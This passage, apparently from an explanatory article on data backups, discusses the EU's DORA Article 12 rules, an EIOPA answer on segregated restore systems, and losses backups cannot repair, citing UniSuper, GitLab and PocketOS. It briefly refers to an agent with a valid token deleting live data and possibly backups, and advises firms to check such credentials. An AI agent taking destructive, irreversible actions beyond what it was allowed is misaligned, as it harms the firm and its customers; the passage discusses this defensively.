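The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act makes several of these precautions mandatory for banks, insurers and other financial firms. Article 12 requires them to decide which data to back up and how often, based on how critical or confidential it is. They must also test their backup and restoration procedures periodically, and set recovery time and recovery point objectives for each function. Elsewhere, the act requires firms to test their recovery plans every year, and all but the smallest must include a switch to backup systems in those tests.

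When firms restore data with their own systems, the act requires those systems to be "physically and logically segregated from the source ICT system". *DORA038*, published by EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions supervisor, answers a question about whether "source" means the live system or the place that stores the backup. It explains that the systems used for restoring must not be directly connected with the main one, and must be secure against unauthorised access and corruption.

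Article 12's requirement for a segregated restore system would help if the live system were compromised or corrupted, because the firm would have somewhere clean to rebuild. It is less specific about an agent with a valid token, since it doesn't mention retention locks or require that credentials for deleting live data not work on the backups. Another article limits access to what "legitimate and approved functions" need, which a supervisor could reasonably read as requiring that separation. A firm that wants protection from its own agents should still check whether their credentials can delete backups, and not assume that a segregated restore system is enough.

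Article 12 also requires firms to check and reconcile data after an incident, including when they rebuild it from outside parties' records. PocketOS isn't a financial firm, but it faced the same task when it compared its old database with Stripe's list of customers.

### Losses that a backup doesn't repair

Restoring even a well-separated backup loses any data entered after the recovery point. A booking platform with continuous backup may lose one reservation, but a company that records payments or medical readings every second could lose thousands of records from a five-minute gap, and some of them may exist nowhere else.

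Backups don't prevent downtime. UniSuper's online services were inaccessible for nine days, according to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup*, although it had good backups and Google's engineers working around the clock. The fund had to restore its network settings, security rules and applications as well as its data. A company that can't tolerate such an outage needs a running standby system as well as backups.

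Backups can't undo a leak, and they can make one more likely because each is another full copy of the data. An agent that can read the vault but can't delete anything in it still has access to everything the production database held on the day of the backup. The company can encrypt the copies, but it then has to protect the key from deletion as carefully as the backups themselves.

Restoring old data can cause new errors. Former employees' accounts may work again, records that customers had asked the company to erase may reappear, and emails that were pending when the backup was made may be sent a second time. GitLab's database numbers new records in sequence, so after the restore it would have reused the numbers of records lost in the missing six hours, and old links could have led to the wrong item. GitLab avoided this by advancing every counter by 100,000 before it reopened the site.
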